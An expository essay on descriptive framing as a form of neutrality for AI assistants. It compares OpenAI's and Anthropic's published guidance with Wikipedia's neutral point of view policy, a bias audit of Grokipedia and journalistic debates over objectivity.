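# Describing Instead of Judging as a Way for AI Assistants to Stay Neutral

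## What descriptive framing is and why AI assistants use it

Descriptive framing is a way of answering questions on which informed people disagree. The speaker explains what the views are, who holds them and how they differ, without saying which is better. Encyclopedias and news agencies used it long before chatbots existed. AI assistants, the chat programs that run on large language models, now use it too. If a user asks ChatGPT (made by OpenAI) or Claude (made by Anthropic) whether the rich should pay more tax, its maker wants the assistant to set out the arguments on each side and leave the choice to the user. Both companies ask for this behaviour in public documents and present it as a form of neutrality. Philosophers, journalists and AI researchers disagree about whether it is neutral.

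### Describing, attributing and refusing

A descriptive claim states how things are. An evaluative claim states, in the speaker's own voice, that something is good, bad, right, wrong, better or worse. "Texas executes prisoners" is descriptive, and "Texas is wrong to execute prisoners" is evaluative. Whether a claim is descriptive or evaluative doesn't depend on whether it is true. "No court has ever condemned an innocent person" is descriptive even though it is false, and "slavery was wrong" is evaluative even though hardly anyone would dispute it.

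A description can include a judgment if it attributes that judgment to someone, as in "opponents call the death penalty cruel". This sentence is true as long as opponents do call the punishment cruel, and a supporter can accept it without conceding anything.

Making no judgment, attributing judgments to other people, and refusing to answer are easy to confuse. A speaker can attribute a judgment and also endorse it, as in "critics rightly call it cruel". A speaker can also make no judgment without reporting anyone else's, for instance by explaining how a court hears an appeal. A speaker who refuses to discuss the death penalty makes no judgment of it but doesn't describe anything either, so this is not descriptive framing.

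Here are four replies to the question "Should the death penalty be abolished?", with each clause marked.

| Reply | Clause | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | "Yes, it should be abolished." | Evaluative |
| | "Courts have condemned innocent people," | Descriptive |
| | "and nobody can reverse an execution." | Descriptive |
| | "That risk outweighs anything the punishment achieves." | Evaluative |
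| Attributed description | "Some countries execute prisoners and others have abolished the practice." | Descriptive |
| | "Supporters say that the worst murderers deserve to die" | Attributed |
| | "and that executions deter other killers." | Attributed |
| | "Opponents call the punishment cruel" | Attributed |
| | "and say that courts will sooner or later kill an innocent person." | Attributed |
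| Comparison | "The sides disagree about a fact: whether executions prevent murders that life imprisonment would not." | Descriptive |
| | "They also disagree about a value: whether anyone can deserve death." | Descriptive |
| | "Many supporters hold that a murderer can," | Attributed |
| | "and many opponents hold that the state may never kill a prisoner," | Attributed |
| | "so proof that executions deter would not end the dispute." | Descriptive |
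| Refusal | "I can't discuss political questions." | Descriptive, but only of the assistant |

Half of the ranking is plain facts. The two evaluative clauses around them make it a ranking, and the facts are there to support those clauses.

The attributed description can blur the difference between facts and values. It presents "the worst murderers deserve to die" and "executions deter other killers" alike as things supporters say, though only the second is a claim researchers can try to test. A reader who sees both presented this way may conclude that deterrence is a matter of taste. The comparison avoids this by separating the disagreement about facts from the one about values. This is harder for the assistant, which has to sort the claims correctly, and the reader still doesn't learn what research on deterrence has found. Both replies count as descriptive framing because neither ranks the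 views.

### Neutral in aim, neutral in effect

The most careful work on what "neutral" means comes from political philosophy, where the question is whether a government may favour some religions or ways of life over others. John Rawls separated neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect. Institutions are neutral in aim if nobody designs them to favour a particular way of life, and neutral in effect if they do not in fact help one. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls claimed neutrality of aim for his own theory but gave up neutrality of effect. Joseph Raz, a leading critic of government neutrality, set a more demanding standard in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On his primary definition, a neutral party helps or hinders both sides equally, and does so because the effect is equal.

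In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), Patten distinguishes the state's intentions in adopting a policy from the policy's probable effects. One test of neutrality looks at the intentions, and the other looks at the effects. Patten thinks both tests fail, in opposite directions.

If neutral intentions are enough to make a law neutral, too many laws qualify. Suppose legislators establish the majority's church only to strengthen the state's authority, with no opinion on whether its teachings are true. Their intention is neutral between religions, yet most people would call an established church a clear case of taking sides. Almost no law would qualify if neutrality required neutral effects. Laws that protect basic liberties make it harder for dull or unpopular ways of life to keep their followers than if the law forced people to stay, and few liberals think anyone is owed compensation for that.

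Both problems carry over to an assistant's answers. An assistant might use the majority's vocabulary on every topic simply because most users find it comfortable. Like the established church, it would then obviously favour one side without intending to. The effect of an answer also depends on what each reader already knows, so no writer can balance it for all readers at once. The last clause of the attributed description of the death penalty may well move a reader who has never thought about wrongful convictions towards abolition. Another reader, who knew about wrongful convictions but had never considered deterrence, may move the other way after reading the same description.

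An assistant that uses descriptive framing does not set out to favour a side, but this does not guarantee that its answers will have a neutral effect. A developer who claims that its assistant has no influence on opinion is making an empirical claim that the style of the answers cannot support.

Patten proposes a further standard, neutrality of treatment, which concerns P, the policy itself. For example, a town opens a field to any team that signs up. Many softball players use it, but there are too few cricketers to get a game together. The effects are unequal, but the town has given both groups the same right. An assistant's answer can meet a similar standard if it gives each view the same care, space and quality of argument, whatever readers then think of those views. This standard is also the easiest to check, because anyone can compare the paragraphs on two views, while an assistant's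 intentions, if it has any, are hard to inspect and effects on opinion take an experiment to measure.

### What the developers instruct

The more detailed instructions are in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document of rules and sample replies describing how the company wants its models to behave. Under the October 2025 version, the assistant should follow the evidence on a factual question such as "Is the Earth flat?" On a moral question such as "Should euthanasia be legal?", it should generally present laws, social norms and differing cultural perspectives "without taking a stance". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026. These mostly concern teenage users, false premises and the assistant's own limits, and neither entry mentions a change to this rule.

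On sensitive topics, the assistant should also avoid subjective terms "unless quoting directly or citing specific sources", so any it uses should be attributed. It should give the strongest arguments for each position and divide its attention according to how widely accepted and how well supported each view is. These two measures can conflict. A belief about deterrence might be popular but poorly supported, and the instruction does not specify which measure should count for more.

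The ranking of the death penalty fails under these rules, and so does the refusal. OpenAI calls refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "itself a form of agenda", arguing that silence favours the status quo. One of its sample violations shows how an evasive answer can look like description. Asked for the story of Tiananmen Square, the assistant praises the square's cultural significance, monuments and large gatherings but never mentions the 1989 massacre. The reply takes no side in any dispute about 1989, but OpenAI rejects it because it dodges the question.

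OpenAI's approved sample answers do not apply its rules consistently. In the answer on taxing the wealthy, the assistant says in its own voice that governments can use the revenue to improve citizens' quality of life, but it attributes the risk of discouraging investment to opponents, with the phrase "opponents suggest". It states other drawbacks in its own voice, hedged with "may". The slip is small, but it occurs in OpenAI's own illustration of balance, so the technique is evidently harder than it looks. On affirmative action, OpenAI approves two replies. In one, the assistant presents the arguments of proponents and critics. In the other, it says that it has no opinions, offers to present perspectives and asks why the user wants to know, which is close to a refusal.

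In a sample reply that OpenAI marks as a violation, the assistant is asked whether it is better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. It answers that adoption "is often considered the better choice" and lists reasons. The assistant is technically reporting a judgment rather than asserting it, but it does not say who holds that judgment, and every reason it gives supports it. OpenAI objects to the reply's moralistic tone.

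OpenAI wants the assistant to take a moral stance on some questions. If someone asks whether genocide is justified or whether slavery should be legal, the assistant should clearly say that these are wrong because they violate fundamental human rights. It should also answer plainly where no valid opposing view exists. It should say "Yes, of course they should!" when asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, and yes when asked whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war. The example reply to "Is it ok to celebrate Independence Day?" begins "Absolutely!", though that answer is less obvious.

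The exception for human rights is hard to apply to the death penalty. Many abolitionists argue that execution violates the right to life, which would put it in the same class as slavery. Supporters deny this. An assistant that treats the death penalty as contested therefore rejects one of the abolitionists' main claims, while one that treats it as a human rights violation accepts that claim, so neither choice is purely descriptive.

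Anthropic gives its model similar instructions but puts more emphasis on treating viewpoints equally. In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic says that it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints with "equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor", a principle it traces to Claude's constitution, the January 2026 document that sets out how the model should think and behave. It rewards such replies in training and repeats the instruction in the system prompt, a standing text that the model receives at the start of each conversation on Claude.ai. Fortune (2025) reported that the prompt includes instructions to avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terminology and be able to pass the "Ideological Turing Test", which means stating a view well enough that its holders would recognise it as their own. Anthropic's example of failure is a model that writes a lengthy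 defence of one position and a single sentence for its opposite. This is neutrality of treatment in Patten's sense, and it requires more than withholding a verdict, because an assistant could decline to take a side on the death penalty and still argue one side far better than the other.

Both companies treat balance as a default that can be changed. The constitution lets an operator (a business that builds its own product on Claude) switch it off. Under OpenAI's rule, a user can ask for a one-sided essay and get it, and a developer can instruct the assistant to oppose affirmative action, in which case the approved reply to "Do you believe in affirmative action?" opens with "No". OpenAI concedes that the user may not know a developer has changed the default. In products where people expect objectivity, especially ChatGPT, it forbids third parties to introduce biases that would undermine users'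 ability to form informed opinions.

### The reasons they give

OpenAI's main argument is that "forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy and personal identity", so an assistant should support people's thinking without steering it. Anthropic likewise wants replies that help people reach their own conclusions. Respect for autonomy is a good reason for an assistant not to try to sway people, but a weaker reason for it to withhold every verdict. A patient who hears a doctor's recommendation and the reasons for it can still turn it down, and may decide better for having heard it.

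Anthropic also wants anyone who consults Claude during an election to be able to trust that the information is accurate and balanced. A death penalty supporter who gets a lecture on abolition may well stop believing the assistant about other things, including the date of the election. But trust depends on how an answer looks to people on different sides, and an answer can look fair while leaving out something important. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) also noted that there is no consensus on what counts as political bias in an AI system.

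Another reason is scale. OpenAI mentions, in discussing harm in general, that its systems interact with hundreds of millions of users, and the point applies especially to opinion. A columnist who opposes the death penalty is one voice among thousands, and readers can easily find another. An assistant with the same opinion would repeat it in private conversations with a large part of the population. Scale also helps answer the doubt that arguments from political philosophy apply to assistants. Patten argues that fairness gives governments a reason to be neutral that does not apply in the same way to individuals. An assistant cannot tax or punish people as a government can, but its reach is closer to a public institution's than to a private person's.

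If a slant matters because it reaches hundreds of millions of people, it matters whether or not anyone intended it. A slight slant in how an assistant words its descriptions reaches as many people as an open opinion would. Scale is the strongest reason for wanting a neutral assistant, and it requires more neutrality than descriptive framing is meant to provide.

AI companies also have self-interested reasons to use descriptive framing. OpenAI lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm as one of its goals for its models, and Axios pointed out that a United States executive order on ideological neutrality has added compliance risks for AI companies.

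All these reasons for neutrality are themselves values. *Neutrality, Political*, an entry in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, observes that a principle of neutrality based on equality or autonomy cannot require neutrality about all values. Critics often treat this as an embarrassment, but Patten disagrees and compares it to a country that stays out of a quarrel between two neighbours to keep the friendship of a third. The country is still neutral in the quarrel, even though its reason is partisan. Patten's account also explains why neutrality has limits. If a state is neutral because people should have a fair chance to direct their own lives, it need not be neutral towards a view that would deny others that chance. The same reasoning gives a basis for OpenAI's exception for slavery, since an assistant that stays neutral out of respect for autonomy has no reason to stay neutral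 about slavery. It does not settle the death penalty, where both sides can claim to respect persons.

There are four positions on what makes an answer neutral. Defenders of descriptive framing, whose best-known model is Wikipedia's rule for its editors, think a neutral writer describes the dispute without judging it, so they would accept either the attributed description or the comparison. Others, many of them journalists, think a writer should state a conclusion when the reasons support one. They would want the reply at least to say what is known about deterrence. Some philosophers argue that no description is free of values, because someone had to choose "execution" over "killing" and decide which arguments to report. The fourth position is that an answer is neutral when both sides approve of it, so the way to judge any of the four replies is to show it to supporters and opponents of the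 death penalty and ask whether they approve.

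## Wikipedia's rule of describing disputes without joining them

People who think description can be neutral have no better example than Wikipedia, which has used descriptive framing for 25 years on almost every subject people argue about. Its volunteers disagree about God, abortion and the death penalty, yet they write the articles on these subjects together. Under a rule they call the neutral point of view, they may describe a dispute in an article but not take part in it.

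### How the rule began

The rule is slightly older than Wikipedia. In 2000 Jimmy Wales, an internet entrepreneur, hired the philosopher Larry Sanger to run Nupedia, a free online encyclopedia with expert authors. Under Nupedia's *Editorial Policy Guidelines* (2000), writers had to ask, for every issue that experts might dispute, whether it was "very difficult or impossible" for a reader to tell which side they were on. They had to mention each opposing view that a significant minority of experts or concerned parties took seriously. If they included objections to one view, they also had to include the most serious objections to its rivals. Every party to the controversy had to be able to agree that the article presented its views fairly.

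Nupedia's review process was very slow, and in January 2001 Wales and Sanger launched Wikipedia, which anyone could edit. They also wrote *NeutralPointOfView*, one of the site's first policy pages, though most of it was Wales's work. He wanted articles that "both supporters and opponents can agree" on. One of his examples was his own belief that laissez-faire capitalism is the best social system. He wrote that an article should not argue for this belief, but should give the arguments of people who hold it and people who don't. He advised contributors to write about what people believe, which is a matter of objective fact even when the belief itself is in dispute.

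Sanger drafted the first full version of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, which defines unbiased writing as "presenting controversial views without asserting them". His main reason was that, on a site anyone can edit, two people who disagree can keep reversing each other's changes for ever. If the article instead explains who holds each view and why, neither has to give way. Early in 2001, advocates were trading barbs on the abortion page and could not agree on which arguments belonged there. Other contributors added a careful account of each position, with its strengths and weaknesses, and the page became easier to organise.

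Sanger also thought that readers would feel free to form their own opinions if they could see that nobody expected them to adopt a particular one. OpenAI now gives much the same reason for its assistant's behaviour.

A neutral article in this sense endorses neither the most popular view nor a compromise between the extremes, since a compromise is also a position in the dispute. It can report what each side thinks of the other's arguments, as long as it doesn't say which side is right. Editors must also do what Sanger called "writing for the enemy", which means adding the best published arguments for views they reject and stating them as sympathetically as they can.

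### The working rules

Sanger summed up the policy as "assert facts, including facts about opinions--but don't assert opinions themselves". He defined a fact as a piece of information about which there is no serious dispute, whether or not it is true. "God exists" is therefore an opinion, and "Thomas Aquinas believed that God exists" is a fact. Under this definition, descriptive claims can be opinions, just as evaluative ones can. For example, Wikipedia's editors have to treat "Executions deter murder" as an opinion because researchers dispute it.

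Wikipedia's editors don't treat "genocide is evil" as a fact, even though by this definition it should count as one, since hardly anyone seriously disputes it. In later versions of the policy, they have used genocide as an example of something an article should not call evil in its own voice, though it may report that a named person did. Wikipedia's rule is stricter than OpenAI's, since OpenAI wants its assistant to say plainly that genocide is wrong. Sanger defended the strictness by predicting that reasonable readers would reach the decent view on their own, while a racist who read a biased article would only become defensive. He gave no evidence for either prediction.

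Undisputed facts need no attribution. If an editor writes that astronomers believe the Earth is round, readers may think that somebody competent disagrees.

Due weight means giving each view space in proportion to its standing in reliable sources, not among editors or the general public. The article on the Earth leaves out modern flat-Earth belief. An article about that belief can describe it at length, as long as readers can tell that it is not the accepted view. An editor can give a view too much weight by placing it first or illustrating it, as well as by writing too much about it.

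The other rules are about wording and tone. Editors should avoid words that carry a judgment, including mild ones such as "claimed", which can suggest that the speaker shouldn't be believed. They should also be equally sympathetic to each side. Sanger pointed out that an article can convey a stance without a single opinionated sentence, for instance by refuting one side's arguments while introducing them.

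Here is how an editor could apply the rules, one at a time, to a biased sentence about the death penalty.

| Rule | Text after the edit |
|---|---|
| (Original) | "Texas still clings to a cruel punishment, the death penalty, which everyone knows does nothing to prevent murder, whatever a few politicians claim." |
| Avoid judgmental words | "Texas uses a cruel punishment, the death penalty, which everyone knows does nothing to prevent murder, whatever a few politicians say." |
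| Attribute opinions | "Texas uses the death penalty, which opponents call cruel. Everyone knows that it does nothing to prevent murder, whatever a few politicians say." |
| Don't state disputed claims as facts | "Texas uses the death penalty, which opponents call cruel. Researchers disagree about whether it prevents murder." |
| Give due weight | "Texas uses the death penalty, which opponents call cruel and supporters call just. Researchers disagree about whether it prevents murder." |
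| Keep an impartial tone | "Texas uses the death penalty. Supporters say that the worst murderers deserve to die, and opponents say that killing a prisoner is cruel. Researchers disagree about whether executions prevent murder." |

"Texas uses the death penalty" stays in Wikipedia's own voice because nobody disputes it. The editor can make most of the other changes by looking at the sentence alone, but has to read the sources to give each view due weight. "Researchers disagree" is fair if the research is divided. If nine out of ten reviews had found no deterrent effect, the same words would mislead, and the editor would have to write that most reviews found none.

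### Does the rule need a view from nowhere?

The most common objection to the policy, even in its first year, was that nobody can write neutrally because nobody is objective. Sanger replied that the rule does not require objectivity or a "view from nowhere", the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase for a standpoint outside every particular perspective. An editor only has to characterise a dispute fairly, so that all the major participants can agree that the result presents their views sympathetically and as completely as possible. Whether anyone can do this was, he said, "an empirical question, not a philosophical one", and he thought the answer was obviously yes, because good academics, textbook writers and journalists do it every day.

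This is a good reply to the objection. A Catholic, an atheist, and a relativist who doubts there is any truth of the matter can all agree on what Aquinas believed about God. Philosophers with strong opinions regularly explain a rival theory in terms that its supporters accept. A biased author can therefore write a fair description, and anyone who doubts it can check it against what the people it describes have written.

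The claim is less purely empirical than Sanger made it sound, because someone has to decide whose agreement counts. Wales set aside "ideologues" who would accept nothing but a forceful statement of their own view, and asked only for text agreeable to "essentially rational people". Sanger required the agreement of the "major" participants. Both limits are sensible but dangerous, because an editor who may dismiss any objector as irrational or minor can never fail the test. The editor needs a standard for who is reasonable that doesn't depend on whether the person likes the article, and can't get one from observation alone.

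The approval test can also conflict with due weight. Sanger suggested that an article on the evolution of horses might have one brief sentence noting that some creationists don't believe horses evolved. A creationist could agree that the sentence is accurate and still object that one sentence is absurdly little. Sanger would not have wanted the editor to add more. Only misdescribing a view is a failure of fair description, but an approval test alone can't show whether people rejected an article for that reason or because their view got little space.

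Sanger also never reported asking the participants in any dispute whether they were satisfied. He pointed to texts that seemed fair to him. His reply establishes that writers with opinions can describe a dispute fairly, but not how often thousands of volunteers do so.

### How slanted the articles are

The economists Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu measured whether an article's vocabulary resembles that of one political party, which is easier to measure than the participants' agreement. Their index uses phrases that members of one party in the US Congress say more often than members of the other. An article that keeps using "civil rights" leans Democratic on this index, and one that keeps using "border security" leans Republican. They call the direction and size of the lean "slant" and its size alone "bias".

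*Collective Intelligence and Neutral Point of View*, a 2012 working paper, applied the index to more than 28,000 articles on US politics over a decade to test Linus' Law, a saying among programmers that with enough eyeballs all bugs are shallow. The published version, *Open Content, Linus' Law, and Neutral Point of View*, reports that articles with more contributors were more neutral, but that most articles got little attention and changed only mildly from their initial slant. Older articles leaned Democratic, and Wikipedia's average moved towards the centre mainly because newer articles had a different slant. Neutrality on average is much weaker than what the policy requires, because two articles that lean in opposite directions can average out to zero while someone who reads only one of them still gets a slanted account.

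Greenstein and Zhu later compared about 4,000 Wikipedia articles with *Encyclopaedia Britannica* articles on the same political topics. Matching topics let them measure which encyclopedia leaned further without deciding what a correct article would contain. Wikipedia leaned further towards the Democrats and had more bias overall, but the difference was negligible among articles that editors had revised substantially. beSpacific's *Do Experts or Collective Intelligence Write with More Bias?*, a summary of the research, attributes part of the contrast to Wikipedia's near-zero storage costs, which allow longer articles that cover more points of view.

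These results support the policy's defenders on one point, that articles edited by many people tend to end up less partisan. They don't show that the rule alone achieves this, since the articles with few edits were under the same rule. The index is also crude. A careful summary of the Republican case for border security will use Republican phrases and so look slanted, however well the editor attributes each claim, while an article that calls a senator a coward might score zero. A score of zero also marks only the midpoint between two American parties, which much of the world would not recognise as the centre.

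### Sanger's charge that Wikipedia abandoned the rule

Sanger left Wikipedia in 2002 and became one of its best-known critics. In *Revive the original neutrality policy* (2025), he argued that Wikipedia's editors had replaced the rule he wrote with a different one under the same name. Under the current policy, articles should represent all the significant views "that have been published by reliable sources". Sanger argues that people with different worldviews disagree about which sources are reliable, so an encyclopedia that settles this in advance takes a side. He says Wikipedia's editors have settled it in favour of globalist, academic, secular and progressive sources.

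Some of Sanger's examples are strong. For four months Wikipedia had an article titled "Grooming gang moral panic in the United Kingdom", about gangs that raped large numbers of girls in British towns. "Moral panic" implies that the alarm was exaggerated, and saying so in Wikipedia's own voice clearly breaks both the current policy and the old one. Editors changed the title after news outlets reported on it. Sanger also objects to how Wikipedia treated the theory that the COVID-19 virus escaped from a laboratory. In June 2025 one article still dismissed it as "not supported by evidence", although Sanger says that mainstream scientists had come to regard it as highly plausible, if unproven. If he is right, the editors failed to keep up with their own sources. Even when editors do keep up, following due weight means repeating whatever mistakes those sources make.

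He proposes that Wikipedia attribute far more claims. Articles would almost never call a claim false, debunked or misinformation in their own voice. They would report that one group believes it and another, perhaps "distinguished experts at leading universities", does not. Competing views would generally get approximately equal space. He wants to delete the policy's warning against false balance because calling a balance false requires deciding who is right.

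Sanger is right that the wording has changed. His early draft gave each view space according to its following "among experts on the subject, or among the concerned parties". The current policy counts only reliable sources, so a view that millions of people hold can now get very little space if few scholars or journalists take it seriously. But Sanger's draft also allowed articles to give minority views less detail, because equal attention might mislead readers about "the shape of the dispute". He also wrote that editors need not "give equal validity" to repugnant views, a phrase he now attacks as a later corruption. On how much space each view should get, today's policy is closer to his early draft than his new proposal is.

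A detailed reply came in July 2026, after Wikipedia's editors had banned Sanger from the site. Bandler (2026) reported in *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’* that they accused him of canvassing, or recruiting outside supporters to sway an internal discussion. Sanger denied this and called the process a "kangaroo court". In the reply, Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026), Britta Gustafson, who has edited Wikipedia since its first months, defends due weight as a working method. She argues that when two editors disagree about a passage, the rule makes both look for better sources, which improves the article. She also says that editors judge reliability by context and don't always prefer academic work.

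Gustafson admits that articles below the most popular tier don't consistently get robust attention. She has recently corrected bias or disinformation in articles on AI regulation, Balkan politicians and wealthy businessmen, among others. This fits Greenstein and Zhu's finding that most articles change little. Her reply is weaker on Sanger's main point. Searching for better sources will settle disputes between editors who agree on what makes a source better, but his complaint is about people who disagree about that.

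### The audit of Grokipedia

In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that its language model Grok writes, as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, compared the two using a definition of neutrality they adapted from Wikipedia's policy. A neutral article should:

1. present all significant viewpoints fairly and proportionally;
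2. avoid taking sides;
3. use fact-focused, non-persuasive language;
4. distinguish facts from opinions;
5. avoid exaggerating fringe views;
6. avoid stating seriously contested assertions as facts;
7. avoid judgmental language;
8. keep an even, impartial tone.

The researchers collected 1,394 pairs of articles on people who served in governments around the world between 2016 and 2023. Four language models (Claude, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek) rated every article on a five-point scale from "strongly biased against" to "strongly biased in favor". The researchers then compared the ratings with political scientists' scores for each politician's party on nine dimensions, including economic policy, immigration and LGBT equality.

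The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, against 29.7% of Wikipedia's. All four models, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as more biased, though the gap was smallest in Grok's ratings. In both encyclopedias the bias was more often in the politician's favour. Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and less favourable to those from socially liberal ones. Wikipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians whose parties support LGBT equality and immigration, but these effects were smaller. In Grokipedia, an article's rating rose by 0.22 of a point when the politician's party was one standard deviation further to the economic right. The largest such effect in Wikipedia, for LGBT equality, was 0.08.

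The comparison between the two encyclopedias is more trustworthy than either score alone. An honest article about a minister who took bribes will be unflattering, and a rater may mistake this for bias. But both articles in a pair are about the same minister, so the minister's record can't explain why one is more flattering. The scores also depend heavily on the rater. Claude rated 35% of Wikipedia's articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 90% neutral, and all four models gave the same rating in 24% of cases.

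Vlahos and colleagues worried that a definition based on Wikipedia's policy would favour Wikipedia. They removed the definition from the instructions and repeated the ratings for 100 pairs, and 86% of the ratings stayed the same. This suggests that most of the ratings didn't depend on the definition's wording, but it doesn't rule out that the models learned what an encyclopedia should sound like partly from Wikipedia, which is a standard source of training text. The researchers have not yet checked the ratings against human judges.

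The audit cannot show why Grokipedia did worse, either. Grokipedia has no community of human editors arguing over each article, but it also has a different author, different instructions and an owner with strong views about Wikipedia.

### What an assistant lacks

An assistant can follow every rule in the table above, but it lacks most of Wikipedia's editorial process. Sanger, in an essay defending neutral writing, concedes that bias is the norm unless someone deliberately removes it, and he recommends that publishers adopt editorial processes as well as guidelines.

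On Wikipedia, a supporter of the death penalty can rewrite a sentence that an opponent wrote, and the opponent can change it back. An assistant writes its answer alone, for one reader. If that reader complains, the assistant may revise the answer, but the complaint comes from only one side, and the next person who asks will probably get something like the original answer.

When two editors can't agree, they argue on the article's talk page, a public page for discussing its text. They cite sources and, if that doesn't settle the dispute, take it to other forums on the site. Later editors can read the whole argument. When an assistant writes "execution" instead of "killing", it leaves no public record of why, and people who prefer "killing" can't object before the reader sees the word.

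Wikipedia also keeps a public history of every edit, which lets editors check one another's contributions for bias, according to Techdirt. Conversations with an AI assistant are private, so if it describes the death penalty one way to a supporter and another way to an opponent, neither will know. Researchers have to look for such differences by asking the assistant the same questions many times.

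Due weight gives editors one measure of how much space a view deserves. Sanger thinks it is the wrong measure, but editors can apply it and show one another how they did. OpenAI's instructions leave open whether a view's popularity or its support counts for more. Anthropic's promise of equal depth for political viewpoints is closer to the equal space Sanger favors than to Wikipedia's proportional space. An assistant that searches the web can cite a source for each view, but one citation per side doesn't show which view has more support.

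In practice, many Wikipedia articles lack opposing editors, just as an assistant's answers do, and an answer may be no worse than an article that three people have edited. A developer can also correct a slanted description for every user at once, which no Wikipedia editor can do. But the developer's own staff decide whether the description was slanted, and the people it misrepresents can't edit it.

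## The journalists' case for stating a conclusion

American journalists have argued for a century over whether to report what each side says or to say which side is right. Many now think that a reporter who has good grounds for a conclusion and leaves it out is misleading the reader.

### From party papers to professed neutrality

Neutral news is a fairly recent idea. In *The Rise of the Fourth Estate*, Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin (2006) counted the party affiliations of daily newspapers in large American cities. In 1870 only 11% were independent, and the rest openly supported the Republicans or the Democrats. By 1920 the independent share was 62%, or 40% excluding papers listed as "independent-Republican" or "independent-Democrat".

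Newspapers' language also became less abusive. In 1872, when newspapers accused leading Republicans of taking bribes in the Crédit Mobilier railway scandal, the Republican *Albany Evening Journal* replied that the libel "was invented by knaves but it is retailed by fools". Newspapers printed the word "slander" about a twelfth as often as the neutral word "January" in the 1850s, and a thirtieth as often by the 1920s. Republican papers covering the Teapot Dome bribery scandal in that decade no longer abused the accusers, though some papers still suppressed stories.

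Gentzkow and colleagues give an economic explanation for neutral reporting. Printing became cheaper and cities grew, so a paper that misinformed its readers had more sales to lose. Schudson (2001), in *The objectivity norm in American journalism*, doubts this because daily readership grew from 3.5 million in 1880 to 33 million in 1920, so many styles of newspaper could make money, and the papers with the largest circulations were stridently partisan. He also argues that profit might explain why reporters began to write neutrally, but not why they came to think it wrong to write any other way. He dates that moral rule to the 1920s, when reporters wanted some of the prestige of science and a way to distinguish themselves from the press agents who fed them stories. The newspaper editors' first national association adopted a code under which news reports "should be free from opinion or bias of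 any kind". In the 1930s publishers used the rule to oppose trade unions, asking how a reporter who joined one could be objective.

### A method of checking or a tone of voice

In 1920 the journalists Walter Lippmann and Charles Merz went through the *New York Times*' coverage of the Russian Revolution. As the reporter Wesley Lowery recounts in Columbia Journalism Review's *A Test of the News* (2023), they found that the paper had reported at least 91 times that the Bolshevik regime was about to collapse. The reporters and editors had seen "not what was, but what men wished to see".

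Lippmann wanted to train journalists in the habits of scientists, such as giving a statement no more credence than it deserves, rather than have them try harder to have no opinions. Streckfuss (1990), in *Objectivity In Journalism*, traced the word "objective" through journalism's books and meetings of the 1920s and found that it first meant this kind of scientific checking. Its advocates believed that people can't be objective and so need a method that compensates. By the time most journalists used the word, it had lost that meaning. Under the rule that survived, as Schudson describes it, reporters should separate facts from values, keep a cool tone and represent each leading side fairly.

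The two meanings lead to different articles. A reporter using Lippmann's method to write about the death penalty would look up the research on whether executions prevent murders. A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed that research in 2012 and concluded that the existing studies could not show whether capital punishment raises the murder rate, lowers it or has no effect. That conclusion is more useful than "researchers disagree" because readers learn from it that neither side can rely on those studies. A reporter who adopted only the cool tone would quote a prosecutor who says executions deter murder and a professor who says they don't.

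### Why critics distrust the neutral tone

Tuchman (1972), in *Objectivity as Strategic Ritual*, attributed the habit of quoting both sides to the risks of the job. Reporters work to deadlines, and a mistake can bring a libel suit or a reprimand from the editor. Reporters who quote other people instead of offering an opinion can answer complaints by saying they followed procedure. Tuchman called this a ritual because it protects the reporter whether or not it brings the reader closer to the truth. Phrases like "supporters say" in an assistant's answers can protect an AI company in the same way.

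Jay Rosen, a press critic at New York University, applied Thomas Nagel's phrase "the view from nowhere" to political reporting. He objected that reporters use their supposed lack of a point of view as a reason for readers to believe them, and he would rather they disclosed their point of view and showed their evidence. The critics Sanger answered had a different complaint, that nobody can write without a point of view. An assistant that begins by announcing that it has no opinions, as in one of OpenAI's approved replies on affirmative action, is giving users the same reason to trust it that Rosen objected to in reporters.

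Lowery, who is Black and has won a Pulitzer Prize, made the most widely debated criticism in a 2020 essay in the *New York Times*. *Objectivity isn’t a magic wand* (2020), in Columbia Journalism Review, quotes his argument that the mainstream press had let white reporters and their bosses decide, almost alone, what counted as objective truth. He called for "moral clarity" instead of a show of neutrality, which he says in his 2023 article produces phrases such as "racially tinged" for plainly racist remarks and "officer-involved shooting" when the police have shot someone. "When the weight of the evidence is clear," he writes, "it is wrong to conceal the truth."

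Lowery says that his critics misread him as wanting to give up on facts. He proposes rigour, a fair hearing for everyone involved, context, openness about the reporter's own interests, nuance and clear language. He also wants newsrooms with a wider range of backgrounds and political inclinations, because each reporter will notice things that others miss. An assistant can't easily copy this last remedy, because millions of people may get their answer from one model, while a newspaper can send a second reporter who sees the matter differently.

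### Baron's defence of objectivity

Martin Baron, who edited the *Boston Globe* and then the *Washington Post*, is the best-known defender of objectivity, and Lowery worked for him twice. Baron doesn't defend giving two sides and stopping there. His favourite example, which he gave in *Marty Baron Shares Insights on His Career, The State of Journalism* (NYU Ethics and Journalism Initiative, 2023), is a column that the *Globe* published the day before he arrived, about a priest accused of abusing as many as 80 children. The columnist reported the plaintiffs' claim that the Catholic Church had known and kept moving the priest from parish to parish, followed by the Church's denial. The column ended by saying that the truth might never come out because the documents were under court seal.

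At his first news meeting, Baron asked, "Who's telling the truth here?" The *Globe*'s investigation of how the Church had concealed abuse won a Pulitzer Prize in 2003. Baron calls the column an example of balance and the investigation an example of objectivity. In *The Case for Objective, Investigative, and Local Journalism* (2024), he compares reporters to judges, jurors and doctors, who should keep an open mind while they look at the evidence. The comparison supports stating a conclusion, since a judge who only summarised both sides would not have done the job.

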